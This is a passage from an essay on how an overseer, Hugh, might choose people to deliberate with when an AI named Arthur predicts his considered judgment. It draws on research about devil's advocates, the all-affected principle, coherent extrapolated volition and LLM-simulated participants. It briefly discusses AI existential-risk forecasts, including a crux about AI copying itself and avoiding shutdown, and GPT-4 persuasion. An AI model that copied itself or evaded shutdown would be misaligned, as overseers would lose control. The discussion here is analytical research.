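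Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two techniques in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The groups with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to plan. If Hugh mainly wants to find out what his rule takes for granted, he could therefore have the colleague attack the rule without having to defend the lottery.

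Assigned dissent may also be useful alongside sincere dissent. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to persist with a failing course of action or put more into it. Groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options, and the tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Hugh will face a similar temptation to persist if he adopts the age rule and complaints start to arrive. He might then want the geriatrician there because she means what she says, and the colleague because his job is to keep raising objections when everyone else is tired of them.

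### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The students choosing a pilot had held their opinions for only a few minutes. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with much firmer views to learn why the tournament run by Karger and colleagues had changed so few minds. It ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what they disagree about and what evidence would settle it.

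Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The organizers asked each pair to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

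The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each moved by a fifth, and the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. The discussions may have caused little of even this small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and there was no control group to show how much people would have changed their minds without the project.

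The researchers found evidence that the disagreement didn't come from the two sides misunderstanding each other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other's position, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. A reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary that the concerned group's list began with the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the skeptics' version left this out. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, it is hard to explain a gap this large by one missing argument.

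The project did produce a clearer account of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40 percent among the concerned and 30 percent among the skeptics, that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind within a thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about evidence, because the skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems actually doing dangerous things.

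Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration describe something similar. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 of them. They rarely gave up their original theories but often came away with a better understanding of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These are probably the favorable cases, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

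### Agreeing on what to check

An opponent who doesn't persuade Hugh can still affect what Arthur does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hugh rates the age rule 0.60, the geriatrician rates it 0.20, and an evening's argument changes neither rating. They do discover that she expects most ties to involve patients less than five years apart in age, while he expects few to.

| | Chance that most ties involve patients under five years apart | Rating of the rule if they do | Rating if they don't |
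|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | 20% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Geriatrician | 80% | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Hugh's rating of 0.60 for the age rule is the average of 0.40 if close ties are common and 0.65 if they are rare, weighted by how likely he thinks each case is. The geriatrician's 0.20 comes from her own figures in the same way. Arthur can check the hospital's records to see how common close ties are, and either answer reduces the gap between the two ratings from 0.40 to 0.25. The answer also determines what Arthur does, because Hugh rates the lottery 0.55, which is higher than the age rule if close ties are common and lower if they are rare. The geriatrician has shown Hugh a fact that his decision depends on, without changing his values.

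This works because they disagree about what the records will show. If both had thought close ties equally likely, checking might have brought them closer in one case but would have driven them further apart in the other, and on average the gap would have stayed the same. (This assumes that Hugh would favor the rule more than she does whatever the records show.) Good cruxes can therefore be hard to find. The AI project's participants and organizers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and one of the best was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

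Capable opponents who understand each other can therefore reflect for a long time and still disagree. If that is true of overseers generally, an AI that follows Hugh's considered judgment may keep acting differently from one that follows the geriatrician's, however long they talk. That is good for fidelity in one respect, because Hugh's judgment stays his own. But the two groups of forecasters were estimating the same probability, so at least one group was badly wrong, and long argument with opponents didn't correct the error. An overseer who keeps his view after weeks of such argument shouldn't take that as proof that he is right.

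Like the tournament, the project is weaker evidence about Hugh himself, who is close to undecided. Two months of part-time work is also short compared with a hypothetical process of reflection that could last for years. But the disagreement seemed to rest partly on broad assumptions, such as whether the world usually changes slowly, and it isn't obvious that more of the same discussion would have changed those.

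### How opponents can mislead

An opponent who changes Hugh's mind may have done so through skill rather than good reasons. How far people shift can be related to things other than the argument, such as who they think is making it. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed they were arguing with an AI shifted toward their opponent more than people who believed they were arguing with a human. This is only a correlation, and perhaps some people guessed that their opponent was an AI because they found themselves agreeing with it. Either way, the size of the shift in Hugh's rating is a poor measure of how useful the geriatrician was. It would help to apply the earlier test for manipulation, which is whether she could have persuaded him of the opposite just as easily. Another check, like the one that separated the ethicist's reasons from her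 position, is to have a duller speaker who shares the geriatrician's view make the same case.

A hostile opponent is a more serious problem. The students had no reason to care which imaginary pilot got the job, and Nemeth's dissenters were reading from a script, so these experiments didn't test an opponent who badly wants to win. The geriatrician might be one. If she knows that Hugh rates the age rule 0.60 and the lottery 0.55, she knows she only has to lower his rating of the rule by a little more than 0.05. Exaggerating one statistic might be enough, or keeping him talking until he is tired. She may feel justified, since she thinks older people would die because of the rule.

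Hugh can reduce the danger by not telling her his ratings and by having someone else check her facts. He can also ask what evidence would make her view the rule more favorably, and answer the same question himself. Someone who only wants to win has little reason to answer honestly, because Arthur might then find the evidence. But failing to name any evidence doesn't prove bad faith, since a person who opposes the rule on principle may truthfully say that no statistic would change her mind. Hugh should still listen to her argument.

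The opposite mistake is to choose someone weak. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, from a book on group decisions, warns that devil's advocates often fail to challenge the consensus vigorously because they have little to gain by it. An overseer can also end up with a weak sincere opponent by preferring one who is pleasant to argue with. That could be worse than having no opponent, because Hugh would defeat a few poor objections, conclude that he had tested the rule, and become harder to correct later. Nemeth's participants bolstered their first opinions even when the devil's advocate had a good script.

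### An opponent the other side would accept

Hugh is a poor judge of which opponent is strong, because he finds the opponent's conclusion less convincing than his own. People who share that conclusion are better judges of who argues for it well. He could therefore ask a group that opposes the use of age, such as an association of geriatricians, to nominate someone. Researchers on the AI project recruited their concerned participants similarly. They began with recommendations from staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and looked for people who could present the concerned view clearly. The skeptics instead came from the earlier tournament, where the researchers or other participants had noticed that they reasoned well.

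A group asked to nominate a speaker may send its most loyal or combative member. Hugh could ask for three names and state in advance that he wants people who answer questions directly and admit when they are unsure. He would then choose among the three by lot, so that his preference for an easy evening doesn't affect the choice. Arthur could also predict the result of an evening with each of the three. Large differences between the predicted results would suggest that Hugh would be responding to the speaker more than to the case.

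It may also be unclear who the other side is. Some opponents of the age rule want a lottery, some want to treat whoever arrived first, and others object to any fixed rule. The concerned forecasters likewise disagreed about which dangers from AI were most likely. One person can't speak for all these views, so Hugh should either invite an opponent for each view or decide which objection worries him most and find the person who can best explain it.

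The other side can also check how well its spokesperson did. After the evening, Hugh could write a page with the best case against the age rule and send it to several opponents who weren't there. If they say it leaves out their main reason, either the geriatrician didn't mention it or Hugh didn't take it in, and he should hear it before he gives his rating. The AI project's researchers compared the two sides' summaries themselves but never directly asked participants whether their opponents had understood them, and a reader had to point out the missing argument.

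Being a recognized opponent isn't enough if the judge and the opponent have too little in common. For centuries the Catholic Church had an official devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. It dropped the traditional role in 1983 and later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. Spirituality & Health presents this as a welcome move from assigned to sincere dissent. But one of his complaints was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church could hardly count that against her, and it decided his argument was irrelevant. Hugh would probably be just as quick to dismiss someone who thinks public hospitals shouldn't exist. The geriatrician is more useful to him because she also wants to treat patients fairly but disagrees with him about what fairness requires.

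Someone from Hugh's own circle may be better still. The AI project found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because people assume that someone whose reasoning they trust would change their mind only if there were surprising new evidence. A hospital administrator who used to favor the age rule and now opposes it would have the same effect on Hugh. She is sincere, she knows which arguments once convinced her, and he couldn't easily attribute her objections to a geriatrician's loyalties. He would still have to ask why she changed her mind, because she might only have given in to pressure. Her fellow opponents should also confirm that she represents them fairly.

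Some opponents will refuse to take part because they think joining the discussion would make a discriminatory rule look respectable. Hugh can then give their published criticisms to a devil's advocate and ask the opponents to correct his page, which they may be willing to do even if they won't meet him. The geriatrician speaks for people who reject the rule, not for older patients as a group, since some 78-year-olds would accept it.

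## The people affected by the decision

The last group Hugh could deliberate with is the people the age rule could help or harm: the 78-year-old with chronic lung disease, the young man with the same illness, the daughter of the patient who died in intensive care, and the nurse who would apply the rule at the bedside. One reason to invite them is that they know things about their own lives that Hugh doesn't. Another is that they may have a claim to be heard, even if they tell him nothing new.

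### What a witness can and can't do

Suppose the 78-year-old once spent nine days on a ventilator. She can tell Hugh what recovering was like, that she looks after a husband with dementia, and that if she heard about the rule she would probably put off calling an ambulance the next time she couldn't breathe. Hugh may not have considered that last point, and it affects whether the rule would work. But she could make it as a witness in twenty minutes, without staying all evening. She knows much less about other patients' lives than her own, so an interviewer could instead put the same questions to fifty older patients, which would also show whether her fear is common.

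Suppose Hugh's briefing already contains everything she would say. Her testimony would then add nothing, but she could still object to being left out, because she wants a chance to answer his reasons. A witness would leave before Hugh formed those reasons, as the experts do. As a member, she could hear him say that older patients have already had their share of life, and reply that she spent most of hers caring for other people. He would also have to give his reasons to someone who would suffer if he acted on them.

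Hugh could partly meet this claim by sending her a draft of his reasons and reading her answer. The claim can't be a right to get her way, since the young man has the same claim and may want the opposite. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, point out that a vote is only one form of influence. Others include speaking in a council, protesting, and relying on a law that makes officials review how a decision affects people. All of these require a real person. If Arthur merely predicts what the 78-year-old would say, Hugh may get her information without having heard her.

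### A principle that keeps expanding

The idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it is old. Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Its modern form is the all-affected principle. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, states it roughly as the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. The usual justification is self-rule. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that people without a say are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

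Political theorists also hoped to use the principle to decide who belongs in a democracy. A vote can't settle that, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote, and the same regress arises when Hugh asks who should choose his company. The principle seems to avoid this regress by relying on facts about who is affected. According to a 2021 summary of political theorist Robert Goodin's 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, shared territory and history matter only because they tend to give people interlinked interests, so the interests themselves are a better basis for membership.

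Goodin then shows that the principle includes far more people than its supporters expected. Suppose Hugh's hospital can afford either another ventilator or a new ward for newborns. Buying the ventilator changes things for patients with lung disease but not for expectant parents, and building the ward does the reverse. If only people whose situation actually changes have a right to take part, then the patients have that right in one case and the parents in the other, and nobody can know which until the decision is made. It also seems wrong to say that buying the ventilator doesn't affect the parents, since they could have had a new ward instead.

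Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any of the options might affect. But somebody chose those two options, and the money could have gone to a school or to a malaria clinic on another continent, so the choice of options also affects the people who would have used the school or the clinic. Since almost any resource could serve almost anyone, Goodin concludes that the ideal would give virtually everybody a vote on virtually everything. He accepts that this is impossible and suggests that international law could instead require compensation for outsiders whose interests a decision harms.

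Lagerspetz agrees that this is the only coherent reading but thinks it makes the principle useless for its original purpose, because it leaves no boundaries to draw. The principle doesn't identify a second-best group either. If a vote of the whole world is impractical, a national vote isn't necessarily the next best option, because some of the same reasons may count against it.

Hugh's problem is smaller, because Arthur has proposed one rule and the main alternative is a lottery. Those two options might affect anyone in the district who could need a ventilator, along with relatives and staff, but not the whole world. The list would grow if the nurse suggested sending patients to a hospital in the next city when ventilators run out, because Hugh's decision could then affect that hospital's patients too.

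Inviting everyone who might conceivably matter has drawbacks. Goodin argues that including too many people does no harm in a vote, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. But random votes rarely cancel exactly. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people and doesn't affect a million others. If the million vote by tossing coins, the difference between the two sides will typically be about 1,000 votes, so the thousand would lose about 16 percent of the time even if they all agreed. If they split 600 to 400, the side with 600 would lose about 42 percent of the time. Lagerspetz's own objection is that people with nothing at stake vote on prejudice, on mistakes about their interests, or on how they would like their neighbors to live, rather than at random. Hugh isn't counting votes, but extra people would still take up time. In a three-hour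 meeting, six people could speak for half an hour each, while sixty would have three minutes each.

### Only the people whom the rule binds

One way to stop the expansion is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, a feminist of the French Revolution, who argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. The principle is easier to apply because it is usually clear in advance whom a law will bind.

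Including only the people a decision binds fits some cases badly. A fishing quota binds only a country's own fishermen, but Goodin points out that it affects foreign ones too. Fung and Gray take an example from a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but American law doesn't bind the people there. Conversely, Lagerspetz notes that many Finnish laws bind him although he owns too little to obey or break them.

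The result is even stranger in the hospital case. Arthur's rule tells doctors and nurses what to do but requires nothing of patients, so on a strict reading the nurse has a claim to take part and the 78-year-old doesn't. A defender can reasonably reply that patients are subject to the hospital's power even if it gives them no orders. But this reply includes patients because of what the rule does to them, which is close to saying that it affects them. Similarly, in *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties in even the best version of the all-subjected principle, and suggest treating subjection as one part of the all-affected principle.

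### Influence in proportion to stake

Another reply is to include many people but give them unequal influence. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend votes in proportion to how much a decision affects each person. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each person badly wants a different proposal, which the other two people would slightly prefer to reject. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. Suppose instead that votes are weighted by stake, and each person has a stake of 5 in the proposal that matters most to them and 1 in each of the others. Each person then has 5/7, or about 71 percent, of the vote on their own proposal, so all three pass and everybody gets more control over what matters most in their own life.

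The obvious worry is that rich people have a stake in more things. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a strong interest, and that a small gain in control over one's life matters more to people who have little. They reject giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like, and they also reject adjusting people's votes according to how well off they are from the standpoint of justice.

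Proportional influence works well when people care about different things, but the age rule sets the 78-year-old directly against the young man. Suppose they tie for the last ventilator. Either would have a 60 percent chance of survival with it and none without it. A lottery gives each a 30 percent chance, while the age rule raises his to 60 percent and lowers hers to zero. Their stakes are equal if measured by survival, so they should have equal influence. But if he would live another 25 years and she another 5, he stands to gain 7.5 expected years and she stands to lose 1.5, which would give him 83 percent of the influence. Weighting by how well off people are might also favor him, since he has had fewer years of life. The answer depends, as it did for the phrase "equal prospects", on whether Hugh counts lives or years, which is much of what he wanted their help with.

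Having a stake can also be a reason to keep someone out. *Who Should Decide* considers how a university should choose whom to hire. Plausible answers involve members of the university and perhaps outside experts. The applicants have the most at stake, yet hardly anybody would put them on the committee. They take part only as witnesses, by being interviewed. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related criticism that arguments for global democracy don't adequately explain what is wrong with being affected. An applicant who loses a job to a better candidate is worse off but hasn't necessarily been treated unjustly.

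This objection is weaker against co-deliberators than against voters, because Hugh would still make the decision and the 78-year-old wouldn't be judging her own case. He could use the all-affected principle in the most modest way that Fung and Gray describe, as a warning sign. If a rule could badly hurt people who have had no chance to object, he should find out why and talk to some of them. That gives them a claim on his attention but doesn't determine how many seats he should provide.

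### Everyone alive, reflecting together

At the other extreme, an AI could take account of all living people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on these predicted wishes only where they agreed strongly enough.

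The word "together" makes the proposal relevant to Hugh. Yudkowsky says the AI shouldn't predict the person you would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell, because living with others is part of what makes people kinder. The AI could leave out social influences that people would not want to count. So every living person would be a co-deliberator of every other. They would also be something like voters, because there is no single overseer and the result belongs to everyone. But Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority to prevail. In his original version, a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

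He gives several reasons for including everyone. Programmers are ordinary people who have done nothing to deserve a larger vote. They may also be badly wrong about morality, as people who accepted slavery were. And if an AI served only some people's values, others would have a reason to fight over who builds it. To find a fair procedure, he asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda if its programmers were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He wouldn't want them to consult only people who shared their religion, so he concludes that he shouldn't consult only people who share his own outlook. He also rejects giving extra weight to the wise and kind, because whoever defined wisdom and kindness would indirectly be taking control.

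The most serious objection concerns a selfish majority. Suppose 80 percent of people, even after ideal reflection, care only about themselves. They might accept a rule that lets anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule wouldn't harm the 80 percent. Yudkowsky concedes this could happen. He won't write protections into the starting procedure because he expects he would get some of them wrong. But he allows for a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and veto it, but not change it.

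A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds another check. The AI would predict whether the project's contributors, after reflection, would accept or reject humanity's result as a whole. If they would reject it, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if given the power. If the contributors would reject that too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a horrific outcome, but it gives a few people a veto they didn't deserve under the original argument.

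Giving all living people equal weight is open to dispute. Arbital defends it as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. A commenter on the page replies that others could propose weighting people by their present influence, or counting everyone who has ever lived, and that none of these options stands out enough to end the argument. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, the people best able to block the project. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that the procedure would be extremely hard to build and that human values might not converge.

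Most of the reasons for including everyone concern an AI that would shape the whole future, so they give Hugh little reason to consult everyone about ventilators. But he can adapt the question about al-Qaeda and ask how he would want the geriatrician to choose who deliberates with her if she were the overseer. He wouldn't want her to invite only people who reject the use of age, or to leave out young patients because they would upset the others. He could then apply the same standards to his own choice. He should also remember the selfish majority, because local patients might readily agree to a rule that puts people from outside the district last.

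### People who can't attend

Some of the people with the most at stake can't join Hugh. A patient on a ventilator is usually sedated, a baby can't speak, and future patients may not have been born yet. Someone else has to speak for them, and Lagerspetz argues that speaking for someone isn't participation unless the people represented can authorize their representative. A spokesperson for future generations might improve a decision, but those generations wouldn't have taken part in it.

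Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that leaving distant generations out doesn't breach the principle, because we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. A familiar argument supports a similar conclusion. Policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born long after a policy would not have existed without it, and it can't have made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hugh doesn't have to settle this, because someone who will be 75 in forty years is 35 today and can come to the meeting.

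Children are a harder case. Yudkowsky worries that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old's wishes from the infant's mind alone, it might never arrive at an adult human, because the idea that babies should grow up comes from their parents. Arbital still counts young children, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes and partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead. It excludes other mammals because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange and because humans who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. But as Arbital admits, similar arguments would justify consulting only the AI's builders, who could likewise care about everyone else. It answers that nobody needs animals' agreement, because animals don't support or oppose the project. Babies don't either, so this answer seems to address how to avoid conflict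 without settling who deserves a say.

The daughter in Hugh's company is a proxy for her father, and her case shows why proxies are difficult to rely on. Her father never asked her to speak for him at this meeting. She may be mistaken about what he would have said, since he might have given his ventilator to a 20-year-old without hesitation. She also has her own grief and perhaps her own quarrel with the hospital. Her testimony still has value, but Hugh should ask separately what her father said, what she infers he would have wanted, and what she wants herself. For people who left no record, Hugh can use a principle that Lagerspetz attributes to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. Because the test is hypothetical, Hugh can apply it to babies and future patients, although they still can't speak for themselves.

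### When reflection turns into bargaining

People who can attend may have so much to lose that they stop giving reasons and start making deals. When the 78-year-old deliberates, she tries to show that the age rule is unfair. If she bargains instead, she accepts the rule in exchange for a minimum gap of ten years, and the young man agrees because he expects the lottery otherwise. Their compromise might be a good rule, but it mainly shows what each thought they could get. It would have been different if he had been more patient or she had been more frightened.

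The change can happen gradually. Somebody asks the group for a joint recommendation, so each member can now delay it. Members notice this and begin to overstate what they would refuse to accept. The nurse then says her colleagues won't apply any rule based on age. If that is true, Hugh needs to know, because a rule that staff ignore won't work. But it is also a threat, and he can't easily separate the information from the threat while she is negotiating.

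Bargaining can go very badly in the version of Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital. Delegates representing people's extrapolated wishes negotiate in an imaginary parliament, as though a random person would get their way if there were no deal. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) points out that this gives enormous power to a few fanatics who want everyone else to suffer. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose 99 percent of people would create a world worth 1 to everybody, and 1 percent would create a world worth −100 to everyone else. For an ordinary person, a random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Ordinary people would therefore prefer a deal worth 0, in which the fanatics take everything and merely refrain from doing harm. The fanatics would get this deal without persuading anybody, because the world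 they want is so terrible for everyone else.

Cederborg's remedy is to ignore a preference about what happens to a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. Hugh's safeguard is simpler because his companions don't have to agree. If he never asks for a joint recommendation and gives his rating in private, nobody has a vote to trade. They can still pressure him, but they can't hold up the decision until someone gives them what they want.

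### Patients' committee or random panel

A hospital could avoid much of this by consulting a random panel, most of whose members have little at stake. But a panel of twelve might include nobody with lung disease. A committee of affected people would include such patients, but it would probably attract those who already know they are at risk. Most of the young people who would benefit from the age rule don't know they will ever need a ventilator, so they wouldn't think of joining.

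The public deliberations in Canada and London can't show which body would serve Hugh better, because neither project ran a committee of patients and staff alongside its panel. A fair test would give both kinds of group the same question, briefing and moderator, and measure how much members learned, how far their private ratings moved, and whether people outside accepted the result. If the average ratings of groups of the same kind typically vary by 0.10, researchers would need about 16 groups of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 between committees and random panels. To detect a difference of 0.05, which is the gap between Hugh's two options, they would need about 64 of each, or 1,536 people in groups of twelve. A disagreement between one committee and one panel is therefore very weak evidence about either kind of group.

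### Learning or giving in

Suppose Hugh spends an evening with the 78-year-old and, while she is still in the room, lowers his rating of the age rule from 0.60 to 0.45. He may have learned something, or he may have been unable to look at her and defend a rule that could lead to her death. Arthur can estimate how much of the change came from each cause by predicting three ratings.

| Situation | Hugh's rating of the age rule |
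|---|---|
| He reads her account without meeting her | 0.57 |
| He meets her and gives his rating alone the next day | 0.53 |
| He gives his rating while she is in the room | 0.45 |

The drop of 0.03 from reading her account is the most likely of the three to reflect learning, since it depends only on what she had to say. The last 0.08 disappears when she leaves, so it probably comes from embarrassment or politeness. The 0.04 in between is harder to classify, and it determines what Arthur does, because it lowers the age rule from above the lottery's 0.55 to below it. Meeting her may have made Hugh understand a loss he had only read about, or he may simply feel sorry for her.

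Hugh could find out more by meeting the young man a few days later. If his rating goes straight back to 0.57, he is probably siding with whoever he saw last. If it stays near 0.53 after he has listened just as carefully to the young man, whom the lottery could kill, he has more likely learned something about what the rule does to older people.

Pressure can be useful too. If Hugh can't tell the 78-year-old why a younger patient should go first, he may be too embarrassed to state a good reason, or he may have noticed that he doesn't have one. He could write his reason down and send it to several older patients he has never met. If they think someone could honestly give them that reason, even if they disagree with it, his difficulty was probably embarrassment. If they see only the assumption that their lives count for less, he should consider whether they are right before he gives his rating.

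## Simulated participants in place of real ones

Many of the checks suggested so far depend on Arthur predicting evenings that never happen. Arthur could estimate directly that Hugh would finish at 0.52, without writing out his whole conversation with the 78-year-old. But the estimate will be poor unless Arthur has a fairly accurate idea of what she thinks, what she would mention and how Hugh would react. Someone who would be ideal in person may therefore be useless as a simulated participant if Arthur gets them wrong.

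### Who is hard to predict

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. They gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and preferences. This "digital twin" and the real person then answered new questions from 19 studies. The twins' answers were off by about 25 percent of the answer scale on average. On Hugh's scale that would be 0.25, five times the gap between the age rule and the lottery. Some of this error is unavoidable, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. But giving the model these 500-plus answers hardly helped, since a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person was also off by about 25 percent, and one given no information about them was off by 27 percent.

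The errors probably differ from pool to pool. Hugh's three administrators may be the easiest pool to predict, because Arthur has a lot of information about Hugh and they resemble him. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which describes administrators better than it describes the district. But *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) mentions a study in which models did best at reproducing the preferences of young, low-income moderates who hadn't finished high school. In any case, accuracy is a bad reason to prefer peers, because if Arthur fills gaps in its information about the administrators with what it has on Hugh, it will leave out the corrections that made the administrators worth consulting.

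A simulated panel of residents is likely to agree too much. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had a model answer survey questions as 640 invented Koreans with detailed life stories. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical first and second choices 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people matched in the same way. The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where the real survey showed one group favoring a position more than another, the personas had the direction right 49 times and reversed it 51 times. So Arthur could fill its quotas for age and education and still have twelve simulated residents with nearly the same opinion.

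Simulated participants may leave out the opinions Hugh most needs to hear. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared digital twins with real people on a questionnaire about distrust of the health care system, and found that the twins' answers were more tightly clustered and seldom extreme. A panel of twins might never include a patient who distrusts the hospital so much that she would delay calling an ambulance.

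*The Empty Chair* (2025), which describes a tool for raising absent perspectives in discussions, summarizes earlier findings that models do worse with minority views and often caricature the people who hold them. It also cites findings that more personal detail can help, though such detail did little for accuracy in the tests by Peng and colleagues. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes a study in which models playing members of a group sometimes sounded more like outsiders imitating that group. Arthur's version of the 78-year-old might talk all evening about her fear of death, while the real woman would have talked about her husband's dementia.

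### The opponent as a caricature

Sincere opponents may be even harder to simulate, because whoever describes them usually starts with what they oppose. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned real respondents to an American election survey into personas by rewriting their answers as sentences such as "You are a strong Democrat." The personas overstated the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 15 points on a 100-point scale. They also gave their own party every good trait on the list and the opposing party every bad one.

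The researchers suspect that the format is the cause. A survey makes people take a position on everything, including things they rarely think about, and a persona turns each answer into a standing instruction. When the researchers removed the sentences about whom a persona loved and hated, the warmth gap fell to its real size, but the extreme judgments of character remained until they also removed the party label. Adding an irrelevant interest, such as loving soccer, did not help, and no version of the personas matched all the real-world figures.

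If Arthur's description of the geriatrician begins "You believe that age should never break a tie," the simulated geriatrician will probably talk about little else and think worse of Hugh than the real one does. Arthur could instead describe her training and her patients and leave out her conclusion, but it would then have to check whether the simulated geriatrician still opposes the rule.

### Predicting how minds change

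Arthur has to predict Hugh's rating after the discussion, so even a perfect account of what everyone thinks beforehand would not be enough. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models answer questions as personas based on participants in the 2019 Dallas poll, before and after reading balanced briefings. On a 0-to-10 scale of hostility toward the opposing party, the real participants had become 0.21 points less hostile, but GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. The personas of three other models became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, and those of the fifth hardly changed.

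The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the real participants had spent a weekend talking to one another, while the personas only read. The result of a second test is harder to excuse. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the personas of both models became less hostile by 0.75 points. If Arthur behaved like this, it might predict that Hugh would soften toward the geriatrician's view after reading something unrelated to it.

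Jang and colleagues used newer models and matched a real deliberation more closely. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a separate condition, the same agents spoke for three rounds without seeing what the others said. The table shows the share who favored resuming construction, among those who took a side.

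| Stage | Real panel | Six models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |
| After speaking alone | not tested | 27.9% to 48.6% |

Five of the six models gave initial answers that differed significantly from the real panel's. All six ended with a majority for halting construction, although a clear majority of the panel favored resuming it. Each model gave the panel's result correctly when the researchers asked directly, so ignorance of the result doesn't explain the difference. Telling the agents their respondents' real first answers brought the totals closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents kept the side they were given.

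The last two rows are the most worrying for Hugh. Real discussion can do more than solitary thought, as it did for the students who judged news stories, but these agents reached much the same result whether or not they heard anyone else. If Arthur's simulated Hugh were like that, his rating would be nearly the same after an evening with the administrators, the geriatrician or nobody. The earlier test of fidelity, which compares predicted evenings with twenty different groups, would then give Hugh an excellent score, but the score would be worthless because it would only show that the simulated Hugh was unaffected by what others said.

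In another experiment, researchers gave each agent one argument against its current position and varied the stated source. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to "another participant" than when it had no source. When it was labeled as the agent's own earlier statement, 81 to 93 percent switched. The researchers didn't test people, who may also discount what strangers tell them, so the result doesn't prove that the agents discounted their peers too much. But it suggests that a simulated Hugh could be swayed more by what Arthur had already written for him than by the other participants.

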